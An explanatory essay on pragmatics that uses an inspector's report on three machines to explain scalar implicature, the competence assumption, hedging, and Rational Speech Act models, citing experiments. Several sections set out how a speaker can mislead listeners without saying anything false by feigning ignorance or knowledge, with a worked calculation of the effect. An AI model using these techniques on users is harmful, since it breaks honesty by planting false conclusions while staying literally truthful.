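# Strategic hedging and feigned ignorance: how a speaker's displayed knowledge steers what listeners conclude

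## Why does it matter to listeners what a speaker seems to know?

Speakers who hedge strategically or feign ignorance steer what listeners conclude by choosing how well informed to appear. This works because listeners infer a good deal from what a speaker leaves unsaid, and what they infer depends on how much they think the speaker knows. The subject belongs to pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people convey in a particular situation beyond the literal meaning of their words. It also interests philosophers, because it borders on lying, and people who study how sure AI systems sound when they answer questions.

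Suppose an inspector has gone to look at three machines in a workshop. The manager wants to run all three on Monday and asks her how they did. She says, "Some of the machines passed."

Suppose an inspector tells a man that some of his three machines passed. Her statement is false if none passed, but true if two or all three did. He needed to hear about all three, and she must realise that, so he will look for a reason why she didn't say more. It may be that not all of the machines passed. Or she may not know whether they all did, perhaps because she ran out of time before the last test. Or she may know and not want to say. Depending on which explanation he settles on, he will call a mechanic, wait for the last test, or ask somebody else.

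### Grice's maxims

Most linguists start from an account by the British philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treats talk as a joint effort in which each party recognises some common purpose. From this comes the cooperative principle: contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Under it Grice places more specific rules, the maxims, in four groups. Two of them matter for the inspector. The maxim of Quantity is "Make your contribution as informative as is required", with a companion rule against giving more than that. The maxim of Quality is to try to say what is true, which means not saying what you believe to be false and not saying "that for which you lack adequate evidence". (The remaining groups are Relation, be relevant, and Manner, be clear.)

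Grice thought of his maxims as ordinary good sense about working together, as when two people mend a car. When the job calls for four screws, a good helper hands over exactly four. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) shows how to turn Quality, Quantity and Manner into terms for truth, informativity and economy in a formula, which lets a modeller put probabilities on what the manager should conclude.

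Because listeners expect speakers to follow the maxims, a speaker can convey something without saying it. Grice calls what is conveyed this way an implicature. In one of his examples, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The second remark literally means only that the friend has not been to prison, but listeners will want to know what the speaker was implying.

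Grice lists the ways a speaker can fail to follow a maxim, and two of them match explanations the manager could consider. One is a clash, where the speaker cannot be as informative as Quantity requires without saying something for which she has no evidence. An inspector who never reached the third machine is in this position, and can honestly say no more than "some". The other is opting out, where the speaker makes it plain that she won't cooperate as the maxim requires. Grice's example is "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed". He also lists quiet violation, where the speaker breaks a maxim without showing it and so is liable to mislead.

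### From "some" to "not all"

The inference from "some" to "not all" feels immediate, but it has several steps, and one of them is a good deal weaker than the others. The manager can reason like this:

1. The inspector said that some of the machines passed. She could have said "All of the machines passed", which is no longer, tells him more, and is what he needs to hear.
2. If she is cooperative, and was able to say that truthfully and on good evidence, she would have said it.
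3. She didn't. So she does not know that all of the machines passed.
4. She is informed: she knows, one way or the other, whether all of them passed.
5. So she knows that not all of them passed.

Linguists call the result a scalar implicature because "some" and "all" are on a scale of strength. Whenever "all" is true, "some" is also true, but not vice versa. "Or" and "and" form another such pair.

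Step 4 is the competence assumption, the listener's assumption that the speaker knows whether the stronger statement is true. Grice's maxims don't supply this assumption, because they cover what a cooperative speaker does with her knowledge, not how much she has. John Stuart Mill made this point in 1865, a century before Grice's lectures, in a passage quoted in Geurts's *Quantity Implicatures*. His example is a man who says he saw some of your children today. You may infer that he did not see them all, since he would probably have said so if he had, but only if you presuppose that he "must have known whether the children I saw were all or not".

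Sauerland (2004), in *Scalar Implicatures in Complex Sentences*, writes K for "it is certain that", which here means certain to the speaker. Steps 1 to 3 deliver ¬K(all), meaning that the inspector is not certain that all passed. The manager would like to conclude K¬(all), meaning that the inspector is certain that not all passed. The first claim does not entail the second. The manager can get from the first to the second by also assuming K(all) ∨ K¬(all), meaning that the inspector is certain one way or the other. Step 3 has already excluded K(all), so K¬(all) remains. Gerald Gazdar's influential 1979 theory derived the strong conclusion directly. Sauerland sides with the critics who held that the maxims yield only the weak one, and that people supply the rest from what they assume about the speaker. Van Rooij and Schulz (2004), in *Exhaustive interpretation of complex sentences*, take the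 same view and name five earlier authors who share it.

If the manager has no grounds for step 4, he is left at step 3 with an ignorance inference, a conclusion drawn from the speaker's words that she does not know something. This conclusion is weak, because "she does not know that all passed" is compatible with her knowing that one failed. To conclude that "she does not know whether all passed", he also needs some reason to think that she is uninformed, such as having seen her leave before the third test. Van Rooij and Schulz distinguish these two readings, which people confuse in practice. This section uses the word "inference" because Sander, in *The Myth of Epistemic Implicata*, denies that conclusions about a speaker's state of knowledge are implicatures, and the inspector example does not depend on whether Sander is right.

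The same words can lead listeners to different conclusions, depending on whether the speaker seems to know the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example "Some athletes smoke", which in many settings conveys that not all of them do. But as an answer to "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?", it would normally convey that the speaker doesn't know. The question puts the speaker's knowledge in doubt, so the listener can no longer infer that some athletes don't smoke. There is evidence that listeners keep track of what a speaker knows as they interpret what is said. In *Taking the Epistemic Step*, Breheny, Ferguson and Katsos followed people's eye movements during comprehension and found that hearers who draw implicatures are sensitive to the speaker's relevant mental states.

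Sometimes the wording rules out the competence assumption. Suppose the inspector says "The second machine or the third one failed." If she knew that the second had failed, she would have said so, and likewise for the third. The manager cannot then assume that she is informed about each machine, because she would have to know that neither failed, which contradicts what she has just told him. Sauerland analyzes this case in general form and finds that the only strong conclusion left is that the two did not both fail. The inspector appears not to know which machine it was, and she has conveyed this without using a hedge.

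In Grice's best-known example of ignorance, A is planning a holiday in France, wants to visit a friend there, and asks B where the friend lives. B answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." B knows that this is less than A needs, so B probably doesn't know the town. If A assumed that B knew, for every town in the region, whether the friend lived there, A would have to conclude that the friend lived in none of them.

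The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case against Grice. The same style of reasoning yields "the speaker doesn't know" here and "not all" in the case of the athletes, so how can it explain either? The competence assumption seems to me a fair reply to that part of the objection.

Like "All athletes smoke", the statements "Several athletes smoke" and "13% of athletes smoke" are stronger than "Some athletes smoke", yet people who say "some" rarely mean to deny "several" or "13%". It is unclear why listeners compare "some" with "all" but not with these alternatives. The encyclopedia calls this an outstanding problem, and it is one for a general theory. It matters less in the workshop, where the manager's plans for Monday make "all" the relevant comparison.

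Geurts avoids part of the trouble by changing the question. The manager can ask whether the inspector might believe that all three passed, rather than why she avoided a particular word. He can answer that she presumably doesn't, because she would have said so if she did. This reasoning also covers replies without "some", such as "The first and the second passed", but it still takes him only as far as step 3.

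### Taking the conclusion back

An implicature differs from the meaning of a sentence in that the speaker can withdraw it. Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, described a test for this, in which the speaker adds a clause withholding commitment to what the listener would otherwise infer, and we check whether the original statement can still stand. An inspector who says "Some of the machines passed; in fact, all of them did" cancels "not all" without contradicting herself, so "not all" is not part of what "some" means. In another of Grice's examples the inference can't be cancelled, because nobody can intelligibly say that Smith has left off beating his wife and add that they don't mean to imply he ever beat her.

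A speaker can also suspend an implicature, or leave it open, as in "Some of the machines passed, if not all." The linguist Laurence Horn studied clauses of this kind, and Sauerland uses one of Horn's patterns, "and possibly even", to test whether an implicature was there. "In fact, all" overturns step 3 of the manager's reasoning, since the inspector turns out to know that all the machines passed, while "if not all" removes step 4 and makes her seem unsure.

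A speaker can also block an inference by plainly stating her ignorance. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), a driver who is low on petrol hears that there is a station around the corner. The driver will infer that it is open, unless the speaker adds "but I don't know whether it is open". This addition removes the inference even though it only tells the driver about the speaker's knowledge.

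### Choosing how informed to appear

The competence assumption rests largely on how speakers present themselves. A speaker can therefore choose, within limits, whether listeners make it.

A speaker's expressed epistemic state is how much she presents herself as knowing, regardless of what she actually knows. Even a bare statement to some degree presents her as knowing what she says. She can also present herself as knowing more or less than this, honestly or not.

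Suppose a speaker has tested two of three machines and tells her manager, "Two passed, and I think the third will, but I haven't tested it." A hedge is an expression such as "I think" or "as far as I know" that presents a claim as less than knowledge. Her hedge is honest because she doesn't know whether the third machine will pass, and her manager correctly concludes this.

Now suppose she has tested the third machine and it failed, and that she was the one who repaired it last month. If she says "Some passed; I couldn't tell you about the third," she is feigning ignorance. She is unwilling to answer, but she leads the manager to conclude that she doesn't know. If she refused openly, he would wonder what she was hiding. By pleading ignorance, she withholds the answer and still looks cooperative. A milder version is "Some passed, as far as I know", which doesn't claim ignorance outright. This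 is strategic hedging, because she hedges to serve her own interests when a plainer statement would serve him better.

In the opposite case, she never opened the third machine, and her firm sells spare parts. She feigns knowledge by telling the manager, "I've been over all three, and some passed." This gives him step 4, and he takes step 5 himself. He orders parts for a machine that may be sound, though she never said it had failed.

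Reboul (2021), in *Truthfully Misleading*, explains why this appeals to a dishonest speaker. A truthful speaker might say "some" instead of "all" either because she knows that "all" is false or because she doesn't know whether it is true. A speaker caught misleading a listener can therefore point out that her words were true, deny that she meant anything more, or say that she had no further information. Because listeners infer the implicature, and people tend to favour conclusions they reach themselves over those they are given, Reboul argues that an implicature can persuade even though the speaker never commits herself to it.

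Not every speaker can credibly claim ignorance. In one of Reboul's examples, a lawyer asked a witness named Bronson whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts, and he replied that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had one himself. Reboul notes that Bronson could deny having meant to suggest this but could not claim ignorance, presumably because people know whether they have had a bank account. An inspector who signed the test sheet for the third machine has the same problem.

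## What does "as far as I know" do to a statement?

When an inspector says "Some of the machines passed, as far as I know", the last five words signal to her manager that her knowledge may be incomplete. They add no information about the machines, but they are enough to change what he concludes from her claim.

Some expressions that people call hedges work differently. In "The casing is sort of red", "sort of" changes the claim itself. In "The casing is red, I think", the claim is still that the casing is red, and "I think" only weakens the backing for it. If the casing turns out to be orange, the first speaker was more or less right and the second was wrong. In *Hedging in discourse*, van Elswyk sets aside expressions like "sort of" and examines how expressions like "I think" work.

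### What a plain statement signals

van Elswyk's answer, the positional theory, starts from plain statements. A speaker who says "The third machine failed" signals that she knows it failed, although the sentence doesn't mention her. The evidence for this signal is indirect. "I don't know which machine failed. But the third one failed" sounds like a contradiction, even though both sentences could be true at once. The philosopher G. E. Moore first drew attention to oddities of this sort. Another clue is that a listener can meet a plain statement with "How do you know?", a question that takes it for granted that the speaker does know.

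Both judgements reverse when the speaker adds a hedge. "I don't know, but I think the third one failed" is ordinary English, and "How do you know?" is a strange reply to it. van Elswyk concludes that the hedge replaces the default signal with a weaker one. Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, combine a hedge with a claim to know. "Jane left the party, perhaps; indeed, I know this" is bizarre, because a speaker who knows has no reason to say "perhaps". They take this as support for the view that a plain assertion has to meet the standard of knowledge, and that a speaker who hedges avoids claiming to meet it.

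Some philosophers think a standard other than knowledge explains the evidence equally well, and van Elswyk mentions a 2022 paper by Mandelkern and Dorst that challenges the data themselves. But a hedge can steer a listener even if the standard isn't knowledge, as long as the hedged sentence presents the speaker as less sure than the plain one would.

### Which words can hedge, and when

If the default signal is knowledge, only an expression of something weaker, such as "I think", "probably", "I heard" or "might", can override it. "I know" doesn't, because nobody can know something false, so "I know that the third one failed" commits the speaker to the failure as firmly as "The third one failed" does. "The mechanic knows that the third one failed" doesn't hedge either, because it also presents the failure as a fact. Linguists disagree about "must". Van Elswyk considers it too strong to hedge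 because "I don't know, but the third one must have failed" sounds wrong, but admits that it may sound fine to others.

Adding "as far as I know" to a statement limits it to the information the speaker has, which may be incomplete or out of date. The speaker isn't claiming to know that the statement is true, even though the phrase contains "know". She can honestly say "As far as I know, the third one passed" when the third one failed an hour ago. In *Not that I know of*, Hoeksema (2017) found that a related construction, "that I know of", is sensitive to negation in several European languages. English speakers say "The train is not late, that I know of", but not "The train is late, that I know of". Hoeksema's explanation is that a hedge has to tone a statement down, and a strong verb like "know" can do that only under negation.

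A speaker can also hedge without mentioning herself. Asked which machine failed, the inspector might say, "The mechanic said it was the third." Strictly, she has reported only the mechanic's words, and she could add "and he's right". If she adds nothing, listeners usually assume she knows no more about it than he does. An evasive speaker can therefore hide what she saw by reporting what somebody else told her.

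The same words may hedge in one conversation and not in another. Suppose the manager asks, "Which machine failed?" and the inspector replies, "I think the third one failed." He asked about the machines, so her answer is that the third one failed, and "I think" weakens it. If he instead asks, "Do you think the third one failed?", he is asking for her opinion, and the same reply states it without hedging. He would be puzzled if she began with "I don't know, but". Benton and van Elswyk show the same effect with "Jane probably left the party". If the question was "Who left the party?", a listener who disagrees will say that only Jack left. If it was "Who probably left?", he will say that it is improbable that Jane did.

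van Elswyk explains this by treating the reply as a set of layers. The innermost layer is the bare content, that the third one failed. Around it sits "I think", and around the whole sentence sits the unspoken signal "I know". A listener has to connect one of these layers to what came before. If the question was which machine failed, he connects the innermost one, and the nearest label on it is "I think". If the question was about her opinion, he connects "I think the third one failed" as a unit, and the label on that unit is the default, since she presumably knows her own mind. On the positional theory, then, an expression hedges a piece of content when it indicates something weaker than knowledge, when it is the label that tells the listener how somebody stands towards that content, and when that content is what he links to the earlier conversation.

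So a listener can sometimes prevent a hedge. If a manager asks the inspector what she thinks, the inspector can't then use "I think" to back away from her answer.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a hedged statement still counts as an assertion. If it does, and asserting something properly requires knowing it, then every honest "The third one failed, I guess" breaks the rule. That is absurd, because the speaker has admitted to guessing. Benton and van Elswyk therefore see the appeal of calling it a different act, such as a conjecture. More permissive accounts, which let people assert whatever they have supporting reasons for, can count hedged statements as assertions but make it hard to explain why anybody would hedge. Either way, Benton and van Elswyk hold that a speaker takes less responsibility when she signals a weaker position, which is one reason to hedge.

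### What each phrase blocks and what it adds

The inspector's hedge undercuts the competence assumption, so her manager can no longer infer "not all" from "some". It also suggests that she didn't tell him more because she doesn't know more. In Sauerland's notation, the manager already had ¬K(all), that she isn't certain all of them passed, and the hedge gives him reason to add ¬K¬(all), that she isn't certain some of them failed either. Together, these mean that she doesn't know whether all of them passed.

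Feigned ignorance depends on the second effect. An open refusal, such as "Some passed, and I'd rather not discuss the rest", also stops the manager from taking her answer as complete, but it gives him no innocent explanation for what she leaves out.

Five ways of saying "some" differ in both effects:

| The inspector says | Can the manager conclude "not all"? | What he concludes about her knowledge |
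|---|---|---|
| "Some passed" | Yes, if he assumes she is informed | Whatever he already assumed |
| "At least some passed" | No | She doesn't know whether all did |
| "Some passed, as far as I know" | Not safely | Her information may be incomplete |
| "Some of those I checked passed" | Yes, because one she checked seems to have failed | She left at least one unchecked |
| "I checked them all, and some passed" | Yes, with little room for doubt | She knows the result for each machine |

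"At least some passed" allows for all of them passing but doesn't mention what the speaker knows. The manager infers for himself that she doesn't know whether all passed. But if she says "Well, at least *some* passed" in a consoling tone, she accepts that others failed.

"Some passed, as far as I know" is the vaguest of the five. The manager may conclude that the inspector doesn't know how the third machine did, or that her best guess is that some but not all passed. The hedge doesn't logically rule out that she knows of a failure. An inspector could say this if she had watched the third machine break down and only heard from a colleague that the other two were fine.

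"Some of those I checked passed" is easy to misread as a hedge. It limits the claim to the machines she checked, but she still signals that she knows how those did. The manager can therefore conclude that not all of them passed, so not all three did. He can't tell how the unchecked machine would have done. If she had wanted to leave open the possibility that all three were sound, she could have said "The ones I checked passed."

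An inspector who knows that the third machine failed can use any of the first four sentences without saying anything false. It is true that some machines passed, that at least some did, that some did as far as she knows, and that some of those she checked did, even if she checked them all. But an inspector who never opened the third machine would be saying something false if she used the last sentence. In these examples, at least, it is easier for a speaker to appear ignorant than informed without saying anything false.

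### "At least", "more than" and the question being answered

Linguists have studied ignorance inferences mostly with numbers, where it is easy to say what a fuller answer would have been. "At least ten students came" suggests that the speaker doesn't know how many came, and "More than ten students came" seems to suggest this less. The difference is clearer with facts that everybody knows. "A hexagon has at least five sides" sounds as if the speaker isn't sure how many sides a hexagon has, while "A hexagon has more than four sides" is just uninformative.

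One response is to treat the speaker's ignorance as part of the meaning of "at least". Westera and Brasoveanu (2014) argue against this in *Ignorance in context*. On their view, a listener infers ignorance when the question called for an exact answer and the speaker didn't give one, whether she said "at least" or "more than". When no question is stated, listeners have to guess what it was, and they hear a difference between the two expressions because "at least" typically appears where precision matters. To support this, they counted phrases in a large corpus of American English and found that "more than" is more strongly associated with round numbers than "at least" is.

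They then tested the idea with courtroom dialogues. A judge asked a question, a witness answered "I found at most ten of the diamonds under the bed" or "I found less than ten of the diamonds under the bed", and the judge concluded that the witness didn't know exactly how many she had found. Students were told that the witnesses were cooperative and had nothing to hide, and rated on a five-point scale how justified the judge's conclusion was. In the first experiment, 34 students rated it as better justified after "How many of the diamonds did you find?" than after a yes-or-no question that already contained the witness's phrase. In the second, 48 students rated it as better justified after "Exactly how many?" than after "Approximately how many?" The choice between "at most" and "less than" made a reliable difference only after the plain "How many?", which didn't specify how exact the answer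 should be.

This helps a speaker who doesn't want follow-up questions. If the manager asks, "Can I run two machines on Monday?", "Yes, at least two of them are fine" fully answers his question, and he may never wonder about the third. But if he asks, "How many passed?", answering "at least two" makes the speaker look uninformed.

Westera and Brasoveanu tested only "at most" and "less than", and assumed that "at least" and "more than" would behave alike. Cremers, Coppock and colleagues (2022), in *Ignorance implicatures of modified numerals*, tested "at least" and "more than" too and at first got a different result. They recruited 50 people online to read about Mary, who is playing cards and may still have some of hers face down. Mary answers a question from her friend Sue, and the participants, who can see the state of Mary's hand, rate how appropriate her answer is. When Mary had seen all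 her cards and held exactly the number she named, "at least" answers scored about one point lower out of five than when some cards were face down. "More than" answers showed no such drop. When Mary held one card more than the number she named, the drop for "at least" was clear after "how many" questions but faded after "Will you win this round?"

Their next experiment used stories about witnesses and police officers, and asked participants whether they would conclude that the witness knew the exact number. This time "at least" and "more than" suggested ignorance to the same degree, and again less so after yes-or-no questions. To find out why the results differed, Cremers and colleagues kept the police stories but told participants what the witness knew, and asked only whether her answer was appropriate. The two expressions differed again. In a fourth experiment, they repeated the second but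 asked whether the witness did *not* know, and again found no difference between the expressions.

Cremers and colleagues attribute this to perspective. People judging whether an answer is appropriate think like a speaker choosing words for a known state of mind, while people judging what the witness knows think like a listener and often don't consider what else she could have said. A witness who knows the exact number can therefore feign ignorance by saying "more than ten". Listeners who aren't aware that she knows may well conclude that she is unsure, and people who are aware will find nothing wrong with her answer. "At least" would mislead listeners just as well, but informed onlookers would fault it. All these participants had reason to trust the speaker, so the results show what listeners conclude when they suspect nothing.

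Inferring ignorance also seems to take effort. In an eye-tracking study, Alexandropoulou, Dotlacil and Nouwen (2016, *At least ignorance inferences come at a processing cost*) found that readers spent more effort on "at least" plus a number when the speaker in the story was ignorant than when she was knowledgeable.

The results for "or" are less clear-cut. On the usual account, a listener who hears "The second or the third machine failed" first infers that the speaker is certain of neither, and from that concludes that she thinks each one possible. *The ups and downs of ignorance* (Degano, Marty and colleagues, 2025) tested these two conclusions separately. Participants saw three open boxes and a covered "mystery box", which they knew had the same contents as one of the open boxes. A character who also knew this said, "The mystery box contains a yellow ball or a blue ball." When every open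 box held a yellow ball and at least one also held a blue ball, the character could be certain of yellow, yet participants accepted the sentence as readily as plainly true ones. When no box held a blue ball, more than half rejected it.

So people insisted that both options be possible, but not that the speaker be unsure of each. That is hard to reconcile with an account on which listeners conclude that both options are possible only by way of concluding that the speaker is unsure. But these participants could see what the speaker knew, and Cremers and colleagues found no ignorance effect for "more than" in this kind of task. The experiment shows that people accept "or" from a speaker who is sure of one option, but not that a listener who can't see the boxes would guess that she is sure of it.

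### Does the speaker mean that she doesn't know?

When A asks where a friend lives and B answers "somewhere in the South of France", Grice thought B implicates that he doesn't know which town. Sander thinks this breaks Grice's own rule that an implicature can't simply repeat the assumption that the speaker is following the maxims. Grice himself refused to say that a person who asserts something implicates that he believes it, because the maxim of Quality already requires him to believe it. To make sense of B's vague answer, A has to suppose that B would be going beyond his evidence if he said more. But that is already the supposition that B doesn't know the town, so A's inference assumes its own conclusion.

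Sander also argues from Quantity. A wants to know where the friend lives, and B's ignorance doesn't help him find out. At best, it excuses B for not giving a better answer. The same argument applies to "Some of the machines passed." If the manager asked about the machines, he gains most from inferring that not all of them passed. It is less useful to infer that the inspector believes this, and less useful still to infer that she doesn't believe they all passed. Sander concludes that implicatures are normally about the world, and that inferences about a speaker's knowledge are of a different kind.

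Many linguists disagree, at least in how they classify the cases. *A "de-Fregean" semantics (and neo-Gricean pragmatics) for modified and unmodified numerals* treats the ignorance that "at least" conveys as an ordinary Quantity implicature. *How obligatory irrelevance, symmetric alternatives, and dense scales conspire* (Buccola and Haida 2020) starts from nearly the opposite premise to Sander's. On this theory, if a fact is relevant to a conversation, so is whether the speaker believes it. Quantity therefore commits speakers to expressing their belief or ignorance about every relevant fact.

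The disagreement depends on what the listener needs. If the manager only wants to know about the machines, Sander is right that the inspector's ignorance doesn't answer his question. But the manager also has to decide whether to send somebody to test the third machine, and for that decision her ignorance is the most useful thing she could convey. Sander allows that people sometimes talk about what they themselves know, and that there can be implicatures about it when they do. This happens often when somebody has to act on incomplete information, so the exception may be larger than he suggests.

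Sander doesn't deny that listeners draw these conclusions, so the experimental results hold whichever side is right. Westera and Brasoveanu call them "inferences" because they don't want to claim that ignorance is always part of what the speaker meant. The classification matters more for judging the speaker. Suppose B knows the town and still says "Somewhere in the South of France." If his ignorance is an implicature, he has conveyed something false, but if Sander is right, everything B meant was true, and he misled A by letting A keep assuming that B was being cooperative. A speaker who says "as far as I know" can rely less on this defence, because she has herself brought up how much she knows.

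## How can the steering be modelled?

A hedge may change a listener's belief a lot or hardly at all, depending on how probable the listener already thought the stronger statement was and how much they thought the speaker knew. A model can represent both factors as numbers.

Researchers usually model this steering with the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, a probabilistic model in which a listener interprets words by reasoning about why a speaker with given knowledge and goals would choose them. *Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) presents a version in which the speaker may have seen only part of what she is talking about.

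### The equations

For the inspector and her three machines, the state *s* is the number that passed, from zero to three, and she can say that none, some or all of them passed.

The model starts with a literal listener, who knows what the words mean and does no further reasoning. He rules out the states in which the sentence *w* is false and treats the rest as equally likely:

Literal(s | w) = 1/n if w is true in s, otherwise 0, where n is the number of states in which w is true

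"Some" is true in three states, so each gets 1/3. "All" is true in only one, which gets the whole probability. The value to the speaker of saying *w* when the state is *s* is the logarithm of the probability that this listener would then give to the truth:

U(w; s) = ln Literal(s | w)

If all three machines passed, "all" is worth ln(1) = 0 and "some" is worth ln(1/3) ≈ −1.1. A false sentence is worth minus infinity.

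The speaker has access *a*, the number of machines she tested, and an observation *o*, the number of those that passed. She may still be unsure of the state, so she averages the value of each sentence over the states she thinks possible, and favours sentences with a higher average:

Speaker(w | o, a) ∝ exp(α · E[U(w; s)])

The parameter α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best sentence. Schwarz explains in *RSA models of scalar implicature* that the speaker always picks the best sentence when α is infinite and chooses at random when α is zero.

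The listener knows how many machines she tested but not what she found. So he adds up over the findings she could have made in each state, and then applies Bayes' rule, weighting each state by how likely he thought it was beforehand:

Speaker(w | s, a) = Σₒ Speaker(w | o, a) · P(o | s, a)

Listener(s | w, a) ∝ Speaker(w | s, a) · P(s)

Suppose she tested all three machines, α is 1, and the manager initially thinks the four states equally likely. If three machines passed, "all" and "some" have weights of 1 and 1/3, so she says "some" a quarter of the time. If one or two passed, "some" is the only true sentence she can say. When the manager hears "some", he therefore gives weights of 1, 1 and 1/4 to one, two and three passes. The probability that all three passed is then 1/9, compared with 1/3 for the literal listener. With an α of 3.4, the value that best fitted Goodman and Stuhlmüller's data,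 it is about 1%.

If she tested only two machines and both passed, "all" would be false if the third failed. An average that includes minus infinity is minus infinity, so she can't say "all", however likely she thinks it is. The online textbook chapter *Modeling pragmatic inference* gives the general rule that the speaker uses a sentence only if she is certain it is true. Her "some" is therefore no sign that "all" is false, and the manager finds two passes and three passes equally likely. In the model, the number *a* replaces the competence assumption, which was step 4 of his reasoning in the workshop.

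It matters that the speaker averages over the states she thinks possible before she chooses her words. In some teaching versions of the model, she in effect picks one of those states and finds the best words for it. Schwarz, in *RSA models with partially informed speakers*, points out that such a speaker, having seen only two of three apples, both red, would strongly prefer to say that all three are red.

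### Laura's letters

Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested the model on 50 people online. One of their stories began "Letters to Laura's company almost always have checks inside", and three letters had arrived that day. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of letters with checks, from zero to three. Laura then told them on the phone how many letters she had looked at, and that some of the letters had checks inside. They bet again, and finally bet on whether Laura knew the exact number. Each participant read about one speaker who had looked at one object, one who had looked at two and one who had looked at all three. The story said "almost always" to raise the first bets on three letters, so that a low bet afterwards could be attributed to "some".

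When the speaker had looked at all three, participants bet far less on three than on two, so they had inferred "not all". When she had looked at only one or two, they did not bet significantly more on two than on three, and the inference disappeared.

Participants in this experiment had only Laura's statement, "I have looked at 2 of the 3 letters", and didn't see her open any envelopes, so the experiment varied the knowledge she expressed. They would have read the same text if she had been pretending. The experiment is therefore a fair test of how a claim of ignorance affects a listener who has no reason to distrust it, whether or not the claim is true.

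Participants did not entirely believe Laura. When she said she had looked at one letter, they still bet $27 on average that she knew the exact number, compared with $35 after two letters and $93 after three. Goodman and Stuhlmüller suggest that she might have found out some other way. For the main comparison, they dropped every trial in which a participant bet less than $70 on the expected answer about her knowledge. Judging by the degrees of freedom of their tests, this left 29 of the 50 trials in the two-letter condition. The disappearance of the "not all" inference was therefore found among participants who believed Laura, and the comparison excluded many who doubted her. A further analysis included the dropped trials and used each participant's own bets about the letters and Laura's knowledge as inputs to the model. The model's predictions still correlated at .95 with the average answers.

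The second experiment replaced "some" with number words. If a speaker has looked at two of the three letters and says that one has a check, the other letter they looked at must not have one. Participants bet more on one letter having a check than on three, but not significantly more on one than on two. The inference was partly cancelled, as the model predicts, which is harder to explain if people simply either infer "not all" or don't.

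The model's predictions correlated with average bets at .96, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the researchers chose its two free parameters to fit the same bets. The best-fitting base rate was 0.62 per letter, which means all three letters would hold checks about 24% of the time, far from "almost always".

The central effect has held up in English. In *How people talk affects the implicatures that others make*, Zhang, Bergen and colleagues ran the letters story and others like it with groups of 240, 240 and 390 people, and asked for the percentage chance that all the letters had checks. Estimates were about 18, 15 and 14 percentage points lower when the speaker had looked at everything. They told participants, in the question, to assume that she was describing her knowledge accurately, which again removed any reason for doubt.

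Zhang and colleagues also varied how the speakers in the other stories talked. If those speakers used figures, as in "3 of today's rooms have working smoke detectors", listeners were more likely to take a partly informed speaker's "some" to mean "not all". In the model, this happens because a speaker who has looked at two letters and found two checks can now say "two", so if she says "some", she probably found only one. This effect was weaker than the effect of knowledge and was significant in two of the three experiments. *Scalar Implicature is Sensitive to Contextual Alternatives* (2023) replicated the effect of knowledge in all four of its preregistered experiments and found a significant effect of figures in two. An inspector who normally reports in figures will therefore have more trouble concealing a result with a vague "some".

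The results are less clear in Polish. Skoczeń and Smywiński-Pohl, in *Investigating cross-linguistic differences in the pragmatics of scalar terms*, repeated the "some" experiment with 50 students and the Polish word *niektóre*. When the speaker had looked at two of the three objects, participants still bet about 31 points more on two than on three. Rewording the sentence as "some of all of the letters" hardly reduced this gap. The researchers suspect that Polish speakers carry over the inference they usually draw from informed speakers. The participants also seem to have ignored "almost always" when they placed their first bets. If they doubted from the start that all the letters held checks, their low bets on three are weak evidence that they inferred "not all" from *niektóre*.

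*Numeral terms and the predictive potential of Bayesian updating* (Skoczeń and Smywiński-Pohl, 2021), a study of number words, supports that second explanation. One experiment, with Polish adults of various ages, failed to replicate the original result. In the condition that did not replicate, participants had bet 63 of their 100 units of money on two objects and only 14 on three before the speaker said anything. A later experiment, with students and a screen that made "almost always" harder to skip, reproduced the original pattern. Skoczeń and Smywiński-Pohl also criticise the $70 rule. In the first of these experiments, it removed more than half of the trials in each condition with a partly informed speaker, although the significance tests gave the same results without it.

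### When the listener has to guess what she knows

Laura announced how many letters she had looked at. Most speakers don't, so the listener has to work out the state, the speaker's access and what she observed all at once:

Listener(s, a, o | w) ∝ Speaker(w | o, a) · P(s, a, o)

Scontras and colleagues note that in older accounts the listener either makes the competence assumption or doesn't. In this model he can hold it to any degree, and the speaker's words can change that degree. Hearing "all" makes him think she knows more, because only someone who has checked everything can say it.

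Schwarz models a speaker who says which juices are available. If the listener is certain that she is fully informed, he can't interpret "We have apple or orange juice", because an informed speaker would always choose a more exact sentence and Bayes' rule is undefined for an observation with zero probability. Schwarz then has the listener assign a probability of 0.7 to her knowing about both juices and 0.1 to each of three kinds of partial knowledge. The listener now infers from "apple or orange" that she knows only that at least one of them is available, which is an ignorance inference. After hearing "We have apple juice", he is 82% confident that there is no orange juice and 18% confident that there is some but she doesn't know about it.

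### The inspector's three moves

The same approach can be applied to the workshop. Suppose that each machine passes with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Before the inspector speaks, the manager's probability that all three passed is 0.8³ = 0.512. He gives probability *q* to her having tested all three machines and 1 − *q* to her having tested two. The arithmetic is shorter if we take α to be infinite, which means that she always uses the most informative sentence she is sure of.

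An inspector who tested all three says "Some passed" when one or two did, which has a probability of 0.48. An inspector who tested two says it whenever at least one of those passed, which has a probability of 0.96. That includes every case in which all three machines are sound, because she can never be sure enough to say "all". So:

P(all passed | "some passed") = 0.512(1 − q) / (0.48q + 0.96(1 − q))

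| Manager's credence that she tested all three, before she speaks | His belief that all passed, after "Some passed" | His credence that she tested all three, after "Some passed" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 0 |

The inspector can't change the machines, but she can change *q*, and she has three ways of profiting from that.

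Suppose that she tested all three machines, the third failed, and she had repaired it last month. If she says only "Some passed" to a manager who thinks she is well informed, his belief that all three are sound drops to 0.10. He has drawn a true conclusion that she doesn't want him to draw. If she instead feigns ignorance by saying "Some passed; I couldn't tell you about the third", and this lowers *q* from 0.9 to 0.1, his belief that all three are sound is 0.51, almost the same as the 0.512 he started with.

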